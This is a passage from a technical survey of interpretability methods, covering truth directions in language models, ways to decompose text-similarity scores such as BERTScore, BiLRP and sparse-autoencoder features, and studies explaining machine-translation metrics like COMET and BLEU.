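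The last row is a problem for the claim that the direction represents truth. Its direction comes from texts that are neither true nor false and end in either a likely or an unlikely word. Shifting along that direction had an effect of 0.70, nearly as large as the effect for the direction from the cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because true claims about Spanish words are also much more probable text (a correlation of 0.95), but they don't explain the strength of the effect. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using their simple statements.

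*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a model would learn such a direction. In the paper's artificial training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so telling true from false helped a one-layer model predict the text that followed. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line.

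### Later challenges to the truth direction

The hardest question has been how far the direction carries over to other statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of several models. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. At those layers, the probes seem to have detected whether the city and country match, or some other surface feature whose relation to truth is reversed by "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

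Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along a direction that reverses with negation and how much lay along one that doesn't. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.10 respectively at layer 7, and both were about 0.33 at layer 12. In later layers, the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share. Plots of layer 7, layer 12 and a later layer would suggest three different accounts of how the model represents truth.

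*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe, which would fit the improvement Marks and Tegmark saw in larger models. Poulis and colleagues found that the directions were reliable mainly when the model only had to recall facts, and became unreliable when it had to work something out first, for example whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Telling the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the directions and made them carry over better to some factual statements.

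*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks mostly pointed in different directions and failed on one another's tasks. The title somewhat overstates this, because the paper's threshold for "nearly orthogonal" is a cosine below 0.5, which includes angles only slightly wider than 60 degrees.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separated directions specific to one domain from directions shared across domains, and shifted a model along each while it answered factual questions. Most of the specific directions made the answers more truthful, but the general direction made them less truthful. The paper attributes this to the general direction mixing factual truth with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It suggests that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring a model, but that reliably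 changing the model's behaviour seems to require directions specific to the domain.

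## Can a similarity score be split into parts that a reader can see?

BERTScore calculates its score from a table of cosines, and anyone can print that table. Programs usually colour the cells by value and call the result a heat map. This is the table for the reference "dog bites man" and the candidate "man bites dog", with the same invented cosines as before and the best match in each row in bold:

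| Reference token | "man" (candidate) | "bites" (candidate) | "dog" (candidate) | Adds to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.90** | 0.30 |
| "bites" | 0.50 | **0.90** | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "man" | **0.90** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | | 0.90 |

The reference has three tokens, so each match adds a third of its cosine to the recall, and the three parts add up exactly to 0.90. Precision splits the same way by column. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is not a sum of such parts.

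The heat map is most useful when the candidate contains an error. For the candidate "dog bites", the row for "man" adds 0.17 instead of 0.30, so the reader can see that omitting the victim lowered recall by 0.13. If the scores of 0.91 and 0.84 came from BERTScore, comparing the two heat maps row by row would show which reference words had a worse match in the second translation.

ColBERT, a search model that Omar Khattab and Matei Zaharia introduced in 2020, uses almost the same calculation. It has one encoder for queries and another for passages, finds the best match in the passage for each token of the query, and adds up the cosines without averaging them. With the cosines above, the query "dog bites man" and the passage "man bites dog" would score 2.70. In their survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) consider the two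 methods equally easy to explain, because both scores come from an alignment that a program can highlight.

The heat map shows how the cosines produce the score, but not why each cosine has the value it does. Suppose the candidate were "man strokes dog". The vector for "dog" would now reflect stroking instead of biting, so its cosine with "dog" in the reference might fall from 0.90 to 0.85. The heat map would show a worse match for "dog", although only the verb changed. Opitz and colleagues warn that an alignment of token vectors is not an alignment of the input words and that inspecting it can mislead people.

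Predictions about removing a word have the same weakness. According to the heat map, deleting "man" from "man bites dog" should lower recall to 0.77. The true value would differ somewhat, because the deletion would also change the vectors for "bites" and "dog".

### Why a similarity needs pairs of words

Attribution methods are meant to explain a score, such as a cosine, by tracing it back through the network to the input. For a model with one input, such as a program that labels reviews as positive or negative, they give each word a number for how much it contributed. This does not work for a similarity score, because the credit belongs to the two texts as a pair. If one text had the value 2 and the other 3, and the score were their product, 6, then setting either value to 0 would remove the whole score. Each text would seem to account for all 6 points, which adds up to 12.

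With longer texts, the product splits into many pairs. The metric that compares averaged token vectors gave "man bites dog" a score of 0.95, which is the sum of the nine cosines, 5.7, divided by 6.0. Each pair of tokens therefore contributes its cosine divided by 6.0. The three pairs of identical words contribute 0.15 each, or 0.45 in total. The six pairs of different words, such as "dog" and "bites", contribute 0.083 each, or 0.50 in total, so more than half of the score comes from pairs that few readers would consider a match.

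This split is exact, but it uses the vectors from the end of the network, which already include information from the surrounding words. A method has to trace the calculation back through the network to attribute the score to the input words.

### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, adapted a well-known method for single inputs, integrated gradients, to models that encode two texts separately with the same network. The calculation has four steps:

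1. Choose a neutral reference for each text. They used a row of padding tokens, the blank filler that programs add to make texts equally long.
2. Move from the reference to the real text in *N* equal steps, mixing in a little more of the real text's numbers each time.
3. At each step, measure how much every number in the sentence vector would change if each input number changed slightly. The table of these sensitivities is a Jacobian, and its average over all the steps is the integrated Jacobian.
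4. Combine the integrated Jacobians of the two texts into a contribution for every pair of input numbers.

With **a** and **b** for the inputs, **r** for the references and *J* for the integrated Jacobians, the contribution of input number *i* in one text and *j* in the other is

$$A_{ij}=(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{r}_a)_i\,\big(J_a^{\top}J_b\big)_{ij}\,(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{r}_b)_j$$

Adding up the contributions of the numbers for each pair of tokens gives a table with one cell per pair, laid out like the heat map.

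A network that squares a single input shows why the path is necessary. Inputs of 2 and 3 give outputs of 4 and 9, which multiply to a score of 36. The sensitivity of a square is twice the input, so it averages 2 on the path from 0 to 2 and 3 on the path from 0 to 3. With these averages, the contribution is 2 × (2 × 3) × 3 = 36, the whole score. With the sensitivities at the end points, 4 and 6, it would be 2 × (4 × 6) × 3 = 144.

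The contributions always satisfy the equation

$$\sum_{ij}A_{ij}=f(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})-f(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{r}_b)-f(\mathbf{r}_a,\mathbf{b})+f(\mathbf{r}_a,\mathbf{r}_b)$$

where *f* is the similarity score. They equal the score only if the three terms with a reference are zero, so Möller and colleagues changed the model. They subtracted the reference's vector from every sentence vector, which moves the reference to zero. A vector of zeros has no direction and hence no cosine, so they also replaced the cosine with the dot product. These changes alter the scores, and the model needs further training to make up for them.

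The best model's correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9 (out of 100), which the paper describes as a modest loss. Those figures use cosines, but the table's entries add up to the dot product, and with the dot product the changed model reached only 82.6. A model based on RoBERTa fell further, from 86.1 to 77.7 with cosines.

A 2024 version skips the retraining and works on unmodified models, but the terms that involve the reference input, here padding, no longer vanish. If two texts had a similarity of 0.80 to each other and 0.30 to the padding, and the two rows of padding had a similarity of 1, the contributions would add up to 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 1 = 1.20, rather than 0.80. In their survey, Opitz and colleagues report that the approximate tables correlate "sufficiently" with the exact ones. Lucas Möller is a co-author of both the survey and the method.

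### How many pairs make up a score?

One table from Möller and colleagues covers two sentences about coffee that have a similarity score of 0.82. It connects "coffee" with "coffee", and "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other, as a reader would hope.

In another example, the word "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Its contribution is negative when the method traces the score back to layer 7 or 11, but the table for the final vectors does not show this. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, 38 per cent of the contributions at layer 11 were negative, while 95 per cent at the final vectors were positive. A heat map of the final vectors would therefore not show most of what lowers a score.

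Highlighting only the strongest few pairs may show the reader a total quite different from the score. The largest 5 per cent of contributions, ranked without regard to sign, added up to 77 per cent of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points because large positive and negative contributions cancel. If a score of 0.50 consists of 0.80, −0.70 and 0.40, for example, the largest part alone is 160 per cent of the score and the largest two together are 20 per cent. To bring the standard deviation below 5 per cent, Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78 per cent of all pairs.

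Another limit is that, in practice, the tables for the best model divide the score among token vectors that several layers have already mixed, though less thoroughly than the final ones, and not among the original words. At layer 9, 50 steps brought the sum within about 0.005 of the score. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps, and for earlier layers the error had not begun to settle after 2,500. The method worked better on the RoBERTa model, with an error of about 0.01 at the input itself.

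Möller and colleagues argue that the contributions are provably correct because they add up to the score. But adding up to the score is not enough to show this, since a table that divided the score equally among all pairs would also add up to it and would explain nothing. In a later survey, Möller, Opitz and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that no existing method is guaranteed to be faithful to the model, and recommend treating each method as one independent piece of evidence.

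### BiLRP

BiLRP also produces a table of token pairs, but it passes credit backwards through the network instead of following a path from a neutral text. It starts with one number in the sentence vector and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. If a value of 6 came from contributions of 4 and 2, the two units receive two thirds and one third of the credit. BiLRP repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the tokens.

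Suppose that for one position in the sentence vector, "dog" and "bites" in one text receive 2 and 1, while in the other text they receive 3 and −1. Multiplying every value from one text by every value from the other gives

| | "dog" (3) | "bites" (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" (2) | 6 | −2 |
| "bites" (1) | 3 | −1 |

The four cells add up to 6, which is also the product of the two totals, 3 and 2. BiLRP does this for every position and adds up the tables. With 768 positions, it needs 768 backward passes per sentence. A pair of sentences took about two minutes on the graphics card used by Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*.

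The sum only approximately equals the score, because the network adds some constants that don't come from any token. BiLRP also treats the attention weights, which determine how much information flows between tokens, as fixed numbers, so it can show that "not" influenced the vector of "good" but can't show why the network gave "not" that much weight.

To find out whether such tables are right, researchers need a model whose reasons they know. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), which introduced BiLRP, starts from a similarity rule written by hand, trains a neural network to copy it, and compares the explanations with the rule. Vasileiou and Eberle did something similar for text. They trained a version of BERT to count the nouns that two sentences share, and then measured how closely each method's table matched the true pairs of nouns:

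| Method | Match with the true pairs (cosine) |
|---|---|
| BiLRP | 0.81 |
| Heat map of token vectors | 0.67 |
| Sensitivities at the end point only | 0.62 |

The heat map highlighted identical words of every kind, even those the model had learned to ignore. This is direct evidence that a heat map can look reasonable and still misrepresent a score, at least when a trained network turns the token vectors into the sentence vector. The test assumes that the network counts shared nouns in the obvious way. On new sentences, its counts had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true ones.

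Vasileiou and Eberle also added the words of a sentence one at a time, starting with those a method ranked highest, and measured how quickly the vector approached that of the full sentence. BiLRP's order worked best for all the models they tried. This supports the ranking of the words, but nobody checked the size of the numbers, for example whether removing a pair worth 0.10 lowers the score by 0.10.

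The tables revealed some odd pairings. When Vasileiou and Eberle averaged BERT's token vectors without further training, the largest positive contribution came from pairing the markers at the ends of the two sentences, which have nothing to do with the sentences' meaning. These scores had a correlation of 47.3 with human ratings. In Sentence-BERT, which reached 84.7, this pairing mattered much less and pairs of nouns contributed most. In multilingual BERT, "two" in one sentence and "three" in the other could count as a match.

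### Sentence vectors with named parts

A table of word pairs can show that "two" matched "three", but it has no entry for quantity. In *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, Opitz and Frank (2022) built S3BERT, a model whose vectors have parts for such aspects of meaning. They started with a Sentence-BERT model that produces 384 numbers per sentence. They assigned 16 numbers to each of 15 aspects, including negation, quantity and who does what to whom, and left the remaining 144 unlabelled.

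People chose and named the aspects in advance. To train the model on them, Opitz and Frank used a program to convert 1.5 million pairs of sentences into graphs of their meaning, then measured how similar the graphs were in each aspect. Training pushed the cosine between two sentences' negation parts towards the measured similarity in negation, and likewise for the other aspects. It also kept the overall score close to the original model's. With this second goal, S3BERT's correlation with human ratings was 83.7, slightly above the original's 83.1, so adding the named parts did not reduce accuracy. Without it, the correlation dropped to 51.7.

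The parts also add up. If **F**ₖ and **F**′ₖ are the parts for aspect *k* in two sentence vectors **e** and **e**′, with the unlabelled numbers as one more part, then

$$\cos(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{e}')=\sum_k \frac{\|\mathbf{F}_k\|\,\|\mathbf{F}'_k\|}{\|\mathbf{e}\|\,\|\mathbf{e}'\|}\,\cos(\mathbf{F}_k,\mathbf{F}'_k)$$

Each aspect's cosine counts in proportion to the lengths of its two parts. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" have a similarity of 0.76. The shared concepts raise the score and the different quantities lower it. With invented values, the sum could look like this:

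| Part | Cosine | Weight | Adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| Quantity | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.020 |
| Everything else | 0.825 | 0.60 | 0.495 |
| Total | | | 0.76 |

If the quantities had matched perfectly, the score would have been 0.88. A reader would need the weights as well as the cosines to calculate this.

Whether a part deserves its name is another matter. Opitz and Frank compared the cosines with the graph measurements on 2,500 new pairs of sentences. These are rank correlations out of 100:

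| Aspect | Original model, whole vector | S3BERT, part for this aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 11.5 | 74.6 |
| Concepts | 76.7 | 74.0 |
| Who does what to whom | 48.3 | 60.8 |
| Named people and places | −14.4 | 51.1 |
| Words that refer to the same thing | 23.2 | 43.3 |
| Negation | −2.0 | 33.0 |

The quantity part mostly measures quantity. The negation part captures negation much better than the original model does, but it still correlates only weakly with negation, so a low value is weak evidence that the sentences differ in negation.

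The unlabelled part is a bigger problem. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the cosine of its 144 numbers had a correlation of 99.3 with the overall score, so ranking the pairs by this part alone would give almost the same order as ranking them by the whole vector. The unlabelled part can also contain information about negation. Deleting the negation part therefore changes the score by a known amount, but it would not show what the score would be if the model ignored negation.

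The examples from Opitz and Frank also explain human ratings better than they explain the model's scores. For "two cats are looking at a window" and "a white cat looking out of a window", people rated the similarity 0.52 on average. The quantity part had a cosine of −0.15, which may well be why people rated the pair so low. S3BERT's own score was 0.72, slightly higher than the original model's 0.70. For "A dog is teasing a monkey at the zoo" and the same sentence with the animals swapped, people gave 0.63 and both models gave 0.99. The part for who does what to whom should reflect the swap, but its cosine was 0.96.

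### Yes-or-no questions

Another way to get readable vectors is to make every number the answer to a question. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) has a language model answer a list of yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it mentions time, and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a program compares two such vectors by cosine, the score is

$$\frac{\text{questions with a yes for both texts}}{\sqrt{\text{yes answers for text 1}\times\text{yes answers for text 2}}}$$

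With 4 and 9 yes answers, 3 of them shared, the score is 3/√(4 × 9) = 3/6, or 0.50. Each shared yes adds 1/6. Dropping one of the shared questions would lower the score to 2/√(3 × 8), or 0.41, as the formula predicts. This method passes both tests more easily than any other here, but it explains only its own score, not that of BERTScore or any other existing metric.

The questions usually come from a language model too. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) groups texts by similarity and has the model write questions that separate one group from another. To save money, a smaller trained network then answers them. Its answer counts as yes whenever its output exceeds a threshold, so a reader can trace the score to the answers but can't see the reason for each answer. Even a large model can answer wrongly. In one of the paper's illustrations, the answer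 to "Is the article about AI?" is yes for the text "Apple is a technology company".

Reports differ on how much accuracy question-based vectors lose. Opitz and colleagues found that these vectors beat simple baselines but did not yet seem to match ordinary embeddings, probably because it is hard to find questions that suit every kind of text. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) describes the 2024 framework as comparable to ordinary embeddings and builds on it.

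The number of questions matters as much to a reader. In one specialised comparison, 29 questions did better than an older readable method with 985 features. General-purpose vectors often need 9,000 to 10,000 questions, according to *LDIR* (2025), because a yes-or-no answer holds so little information. *LDIR* replaces the questions with a smaller set of sample texts and records how closely a new text is related to each. That shortens the vector, but the reader has to work out what each sample text stands for.

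### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for readable parts in the embeddings that a model already produces. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector and then restore it. The sparse kind rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. If **w**ⱼ is the direction of feature *j* and cⱼ its strength in a text, the restored vector is

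$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_j c_j\,\mathbf{w}_j$$

where **b** is a constant and nearly all the strengths are 0. O'Neill, Wu and Ye (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, were among the first to apply this to text embeddings. They used more than 420,000 abstracts of papers in computer science and astronomy, and showed that adjusting the features could steer a search.

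Nobody chooses the features in advance, so researchers name each one afterwards by collecting the texts in which it is strongest and asking a language model what they have in common. The names can be strange. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) analysed a search model, SimLM, and found that the query "when does the fall start" and the right passage shared a feature named "Seasonal identity and feminine name trends". Presumably the feature responds to words like "autumn" and "summer", which are both seasons and names.

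To measure how much the rewriting worsens search results, Park and colleagues searched 8.8 million passages with the restored vectors. Each query scored 1 if the correct passage ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on, with 0 if it ranked below tenth. They also gave a language model nine passages that shared a feature and one that did not, and counted how often the model found the odd one out.

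| Features per text | Variance lost | Search score | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | none | 0.411 | – |
| 128 | 11% | 0.371 | 76% |
| 64 | 15% | 0.347 | 81% |
| 48 | 16% | 0.338 | 83% |
| 32 | 19% | 0.328 | 86% |

Using fewer features per text makes them easier to recognise but leaves out more of what the search model uses. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats keeping nearly all the variance as a sign that almost no information is lost. In this case, losing 11 per cent of the variance lowered the search score by 10 per cent. Some of this loss can be avoided. In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) trained the autoencoder to preserve search results as well as the vectors, and report nearly the same accuracy as with the original embeddings.

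The features that two texts share do not normally add up to their similarity, because the directions in the dictionary are not at right angles. Suppose a query is 2**w**₁ + **w**₂ and a passage is **w**₁ + 3**w**₃, with all directions of length 1. If **w**₁ and **w**₃ have a cosine of 0.2, **w**₂ and **w**₁ 0.1, and **w**₂ and **w**₃ 0.3, the dot product is

$$2\times1+6\times0.2+1\times0.1+3\times0.3=4.2$$

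The only shared feature, **w**₁, accounts for 2 of the 4.2. The other 2.2 comes from pairs of different features, which a list of shared features omits. The constant **b** and the autoencoder's reconstruction error add further terms.

Park and colleagues replaced the original score with an exact sum of terms, one for each feature that the query and passage share. With up to 65 features per passage, their search system reached 0.368, compared with 0.411 for SimLM and 0.183 for BM25, a standard method that matches words. For a query about the "womb", it found a passage about the "uterus" that BM25 had missed.

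They also gave people the names and strengths of the features and asked them to predict which of two passages SimLM would rank higher. Participants were right 90 to 94 per cent of the time. But they could also read the query and both passages, and many could probably have guessed the answer from those alone. The main results include no comparison with people who had only the texts.

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, tested removal more directly. They deleted the shared features' directions from the original passage vector and recomputed its cosine with the query. The similarity fell on all seven datasets, and it fell further than when they used features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Keeping only the shared directions raised the similarity, as did deleting the same number of features that the query did not share.

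These results show that the features matter to the score, but some of the effect would occur however the features were described, because deleting directions that are strong in the query usually lowers the passage's cosine with it. Cai and colleagues deleted whole sets of features, which does not test whether any single feature contributes what its description suggests. They also used the same language model, Qwen3-32B, to write the descriptions and to judge how well they fitted.

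*Xetrieval* also bases its explanations on more than the passage's own vector. It trains small networks to predict the embedding a passage would have if a language model had summarised it, stated its purpose or turned it into questions and answers. A feature counts as shared if it appears in any of these versions. For a query about Marx's theory of profit, two of the three features listed, including "Surplus value and capitalist profit", were inactive in the vector that the search model compared with the query.

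A more basic doubt is whether the features are real. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites other 2026 work in which autoencoders with random, untrained directions matched trained ones on the internal vectors of language models. In the paper's own test, on artificial data about shoppers with known habits, training did make a difference. Cai and colleagues likewise found that descriptions fitted trained features better than untrained ones.

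*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) identifies one cause of poor features in language models. A standard autoencoder detects a feature with a dot product, so a long vector can trigger the feature without pointing in its direction. Replacing the dot product with a measure close to cosine similarity raised the best single feature's accuracy at recognising a labelled concept from 0.67 to 0.81. However, a language model rated only about a fifth of the features as interpretable with either method. The length problem should largely not affect sentence embeddings of length 1, but it does affect the token vectors inside BERT and RoBERTa, which BERTScore scales only afterwards.

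## What has explained the scores of text metrics?

Researchers have mostly tried to explain the scores of translation metrics without plots. The 2024 review by Leiter and colleagues describes 37 papers and sorts their explanations into five types, none of which is a projection plot. Some of the papers use embeddings, but they work with the cosines or distances between the original vectors. The field is small. A citation search found 383 papers, of which only 12 explained translation metrics. The reviewers added the rest of the 37 later, including a few about other tasks.

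The table applies the five types to the earlier faulty translation, "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert", in which "bekamen" should be "wurden". The examples are hypothetical and come from the review.

| Type | Example | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Quality aspects | fluency 1, adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) 0.7 | one score |
| Attribution to words | high values for "Dinge" and "kompliziert", a low one for "bekamen" | one score |
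| List of errors | "bekamen" has the wrong sense | one score |
| Changed inputs | the score falls when numbers or the word order change | the metric in general |
| Linguistic properties | the metric relies heavily on shared words and little on meaning | the metric in general |

The fluency of 1 is generous, because "bekamen kompliziert" is ungrammatical in German.

BARTScore is one of the metrics that can report quality aspects. It uses BART, a language model that generates text, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that BART gives to each token of text *B* after reading text *A*:

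$$\text{BARTScore}(A\to B)=\sum_t \ln p(b_t\mid b_{<t},A)$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 would add −0.69, −0.22 and −2.30, for a total of −3.22, so the third token accounts for most of the low score. BARTScore's developers associate the direction from source to candidate with fluency and coherence, and other directions with other aspects. Leiter and colleagues warn that the directions may not fully correspond to these aspects. They also point out that knowing which aspect scored badly doesn't explain why the metric gave it a low score.

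Some explanations describe a translation better than they describe the metric that scored it. Leiter and colleagues argue that if a score is right and an expert finds the explanation convincing, the explanation very probably describes the translation's faults correctly, even if the metric reached the score in another way. That is enough for a translator who wants to improve the text. A developer who wants to improve the metric needs an explanation that is faithful to how the metric worked, because a convincing but unfaithful one could hide the metric's faults. The review criticises the work on attributions and on lists of errors for not testing faithfulness.

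### Predicting scores from four kinds of similarity

To find out what metrics respond to in general, Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, predicted each metric's scores from four kinds of similarity between candidate and reference. They used linear regression, which finds the weights that bring a sum as close as possible to the scores:

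$$\text{score}=\alpha\,\text{sem}+\beta\,\text{syn}+\gamma\,\text{lex}+\delta\,\text{morph}+\epsilon$$

The last term, ε, is the error that remains. The four similarities are:

- **sem**, a human rating of how well the candidate expresses the meaning of the reference
- **syn**, the similarity of the sentence structures. A program draws each sentence as a tree of grammatical relations and counts the edits that turn one tree into the other. Two edits between trees of 6 and 4 words give 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.
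- **lex**, the overlap in single words, ignoring their order
- **morph**, the cosine between averaged static word vectors, which the researchers had adjusted so that words with the same grammatical form, such as two past participles, lie closer together

They standardised all the scores and similarities to put them on a common scale. The table shows the weights for four of the nine metrics on translations into English. BLEURT is a version of BERT trained on human ratings. *R*² is the share of the variation in a metric's scores that the formula reproduces.

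| Metric | Meaning | Structure | Shared words | Word forms | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoverScore | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.64 | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| BLEURT | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Suppose one translation is a standard deviation worse in meaning than another but shares a standard deviation more words with the reference. If the other similarities are equal, the formula predicts that the first translation will score 0.34 standard deviations higher on BERTScore (0.61 − 0.27) but 0.18 lower on BLEURT. Kaster and colleagues give "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" as an example of a pair that could fool BERTScore and MoverScore.

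The weights are given to two decimal places but are less precise than that. Good translations tend to share words with the reference, so a regression can't cleanly separate the effects of meaning and shared words. BLEURT's weight for meaning may also be too high, because it was trained on human ratings from the same yearly contest that supplied the ratings for this study. The weights also depend on the texts. On simple sentences such as "a girl is playing a guitar", BERTScore's weight for meaning was only 0.12.

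Kaster and colleagues therefore tested the role of shared words directly, using sets of three sentences:

- the original: "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California"
- a paraphrase, in which the teenager "is injured by a shark while diving for lobsters"
- a scrambled version: "Shark injures 13-year-old on dive lobster in California"

In 1,452 such sets, the metrics scored the scrambled sentence clearly higher than the paraphrase. The comparison is a little unfair, since a reader can still guess what "on dive lobster" means. A second test used 100 sets from PAWS in which the false sentence could reverse a fact, such as which of two companies bought the other. Here the metrics scored the paraphrase higher on average, but these paraphrases also shared most of their words with the original. Relative to the paraphrase, BERTScore and MoverScore scored the false sentence higher than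 the sentence-vector metrics did, as the regression had suggested.

The regression also led to the prediction that metrics relying on different similarities should work well together. Averaging BERTScore with a multilingual Sentence-BERT improved agreement with human ratings by 8 per cent over the better of the two. Combining metrics with similar weights helped less and often made the result worse.

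A simpler way to study a metric's general behaviour is to compare its scores with separate human ratings for each aspect of quality. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Yari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) did this for 29 metrics and six Indian languages. For translations, the metrics agreed more closely with ratings of fluency than with ratings of adequacy. For summaries, they agreed more closely with ratings of the choice of content than with ratings of the flow between sentences. A difference between scores of 0.91 and 0.84 may therefore mean different things for a translation and for a summary.

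### Metrics without a reference

The regression fit much less well for metrics that compare the candidate directly with the source text, with an *R*² between 0.30 and 0.39 on Chinese-to-English translations. Kaster and colleagues suspected that the multilingual models behind these metrics don't align the languages properly. If so, even a perfect translation would lose part of its score, and some sentences would lose more than others.

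To test this, they added a fifth term to the formula, the metric's score for the source text paired with its Google translation. For XMoverScore, a version of MoverScore that works across languages, *R*² rose from 0.39 to 0.68. For the other four metrics it rose only to between 0.40 and 0.43. Their models had already been trained on pairs of translated sentences, so there was probably less misalignment for the term to explain. Because the fifth term is itself an output of the metric, it shows that part of the score depends on the source sentence, but not which property is responsible.

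Another possible cause was that the human raters had compared the candidates with references, not source texts. When Kaster and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings based on the source, the fit improved slightly for three of the five metrics on German-to-English translations but got worse for all five on Chinese-to-English. This mismatch is therefore probably not the main cause.

### Which words matter to COMET?

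Regression describes how a metric behaves over thousands of texts, but a translator usually wants to know which words lowered one score. Attributions to pairs of words can show this for similarity models. For COMET, *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) gave each word of the translation a single number for its importance and compared these numbers with errors that experts had marked. The researchers reasoned that if COMET lowers its score because of translation errors, the marked words should be the important ones.

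They tried several ways of measuring importance on translations from English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English:

| Importance of a word in the translation | AUC | Marked errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Best cosine with a reference token | 0.679 | 35% |
| Best cosine with a source token | 0.614 | 30% |
| Attention multiplied by sensitivity | 0.669 | 30% |
| Attention alone | 0.608 | 27% |
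| Sensitivity of the score to the word's vector | 0.582 | 25% |

AUC, also called AUROC, is here the probability that a wrong word ranks as more important than a correct one. For the cosines, a low value counts as a sign of an error. If n words are marked as errors, the last column gives the share of them that appear among the n top-ranked words. Even the best method therefore missed almost two thirds of the marked words.

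The winning method is nearly the same as the heat map for BERTScore. It uses the vectors from COMET's own language model to find the best match for each word in the reference. COMET's score comes from a trained network instead, and Rei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how that network produces it. So the method finds likely errors in the translation but does not show how much any of them lowered the score.

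Rei and colleagues also conclude that COMET may rely heavily on the reference and largely ignore the source, because cosines with the source did worse. That may be true, but words in the same language are easier to match, so cosines with the reference could do better regardless of how COMET uses the source.

For comparison, the researchers examined UniTE, a metric that takes the source, translation and reference together as input. Multiplying attention by sensitivity gave its best attributions, with an AUC of 0.693. When the researchers put serious errors into 2,610 correct Chinese-to-English translations, both metrics' attributions were better at locating these than ordinary errors, and best at locating invented content. COMET's attributions were worse at locating errors in negations, names and numbers. UniTE's did better, perhaps because its attention can compare a number in the translation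 directly with the one in the reference. Other researchers had already found that COMET is not sensitive enough to wrong names and numbers, so in this case the attributions reflected a real weakness in the metric.

### Good explanations from weak metrics

Comparing an explanation with human error marks tests its plausibility. Leiter and colleagues showed in 2022 that this test can reveal little about a metric's quality. They used data from a contest in which programs had to score translations without a reference translation and identify the wrong words. One of the contest's baselines was TransQuest, a trained metric, with attributions from LIME, which alters the text in many ways and fits a simple model to the resulting scores.

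They compared this with BLEU, which needs a reference, so they used the output of another translation program as the reference. They calculated the attributions with SHAP, which removes words in many combinations and averages how much each word changes the score.

| Languages | Finding wrong words (AUC): BLEU | Finding wrong words (AUC): TransQuest | Correlation with human scores: BLEU | Correlation with human scores: TransQuest |
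|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian–English | 0.754 | 0.62 | 0.482 | 0.77 |
| Romanian–English | 0.831 | 0.63 | 0.562 | 0.90 |
| Russian–German | 0.795 | 0.40 | 0.490 | 0.50 |
| German–Chinese | 0.633 | 0.46 | 0.275 | 0.34 |

For every language pair, BLEU was better at finding the wrong words but worse at scoring whole sentences. METEOR, another old word-matching metric, found the wrong words about equally well. It also beat TransQuest when the reference was a crude word-by-word translation from a dictionary.

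The comparison varies both the metric and the attribution method. Leiter and colleagues suggest that LIME may have struggled with the more complex model. BLEU also has an advantage at this task because it marks every word that differs from another program's translation, and many of those words will be wrong. Neither point justifies the assumption that attributions which agree with human marks show how a good metric works. For Romanian, TransQuest's scores agreed closely with people's, but its attributions did little better than guessing.

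### Changing one thing at a time

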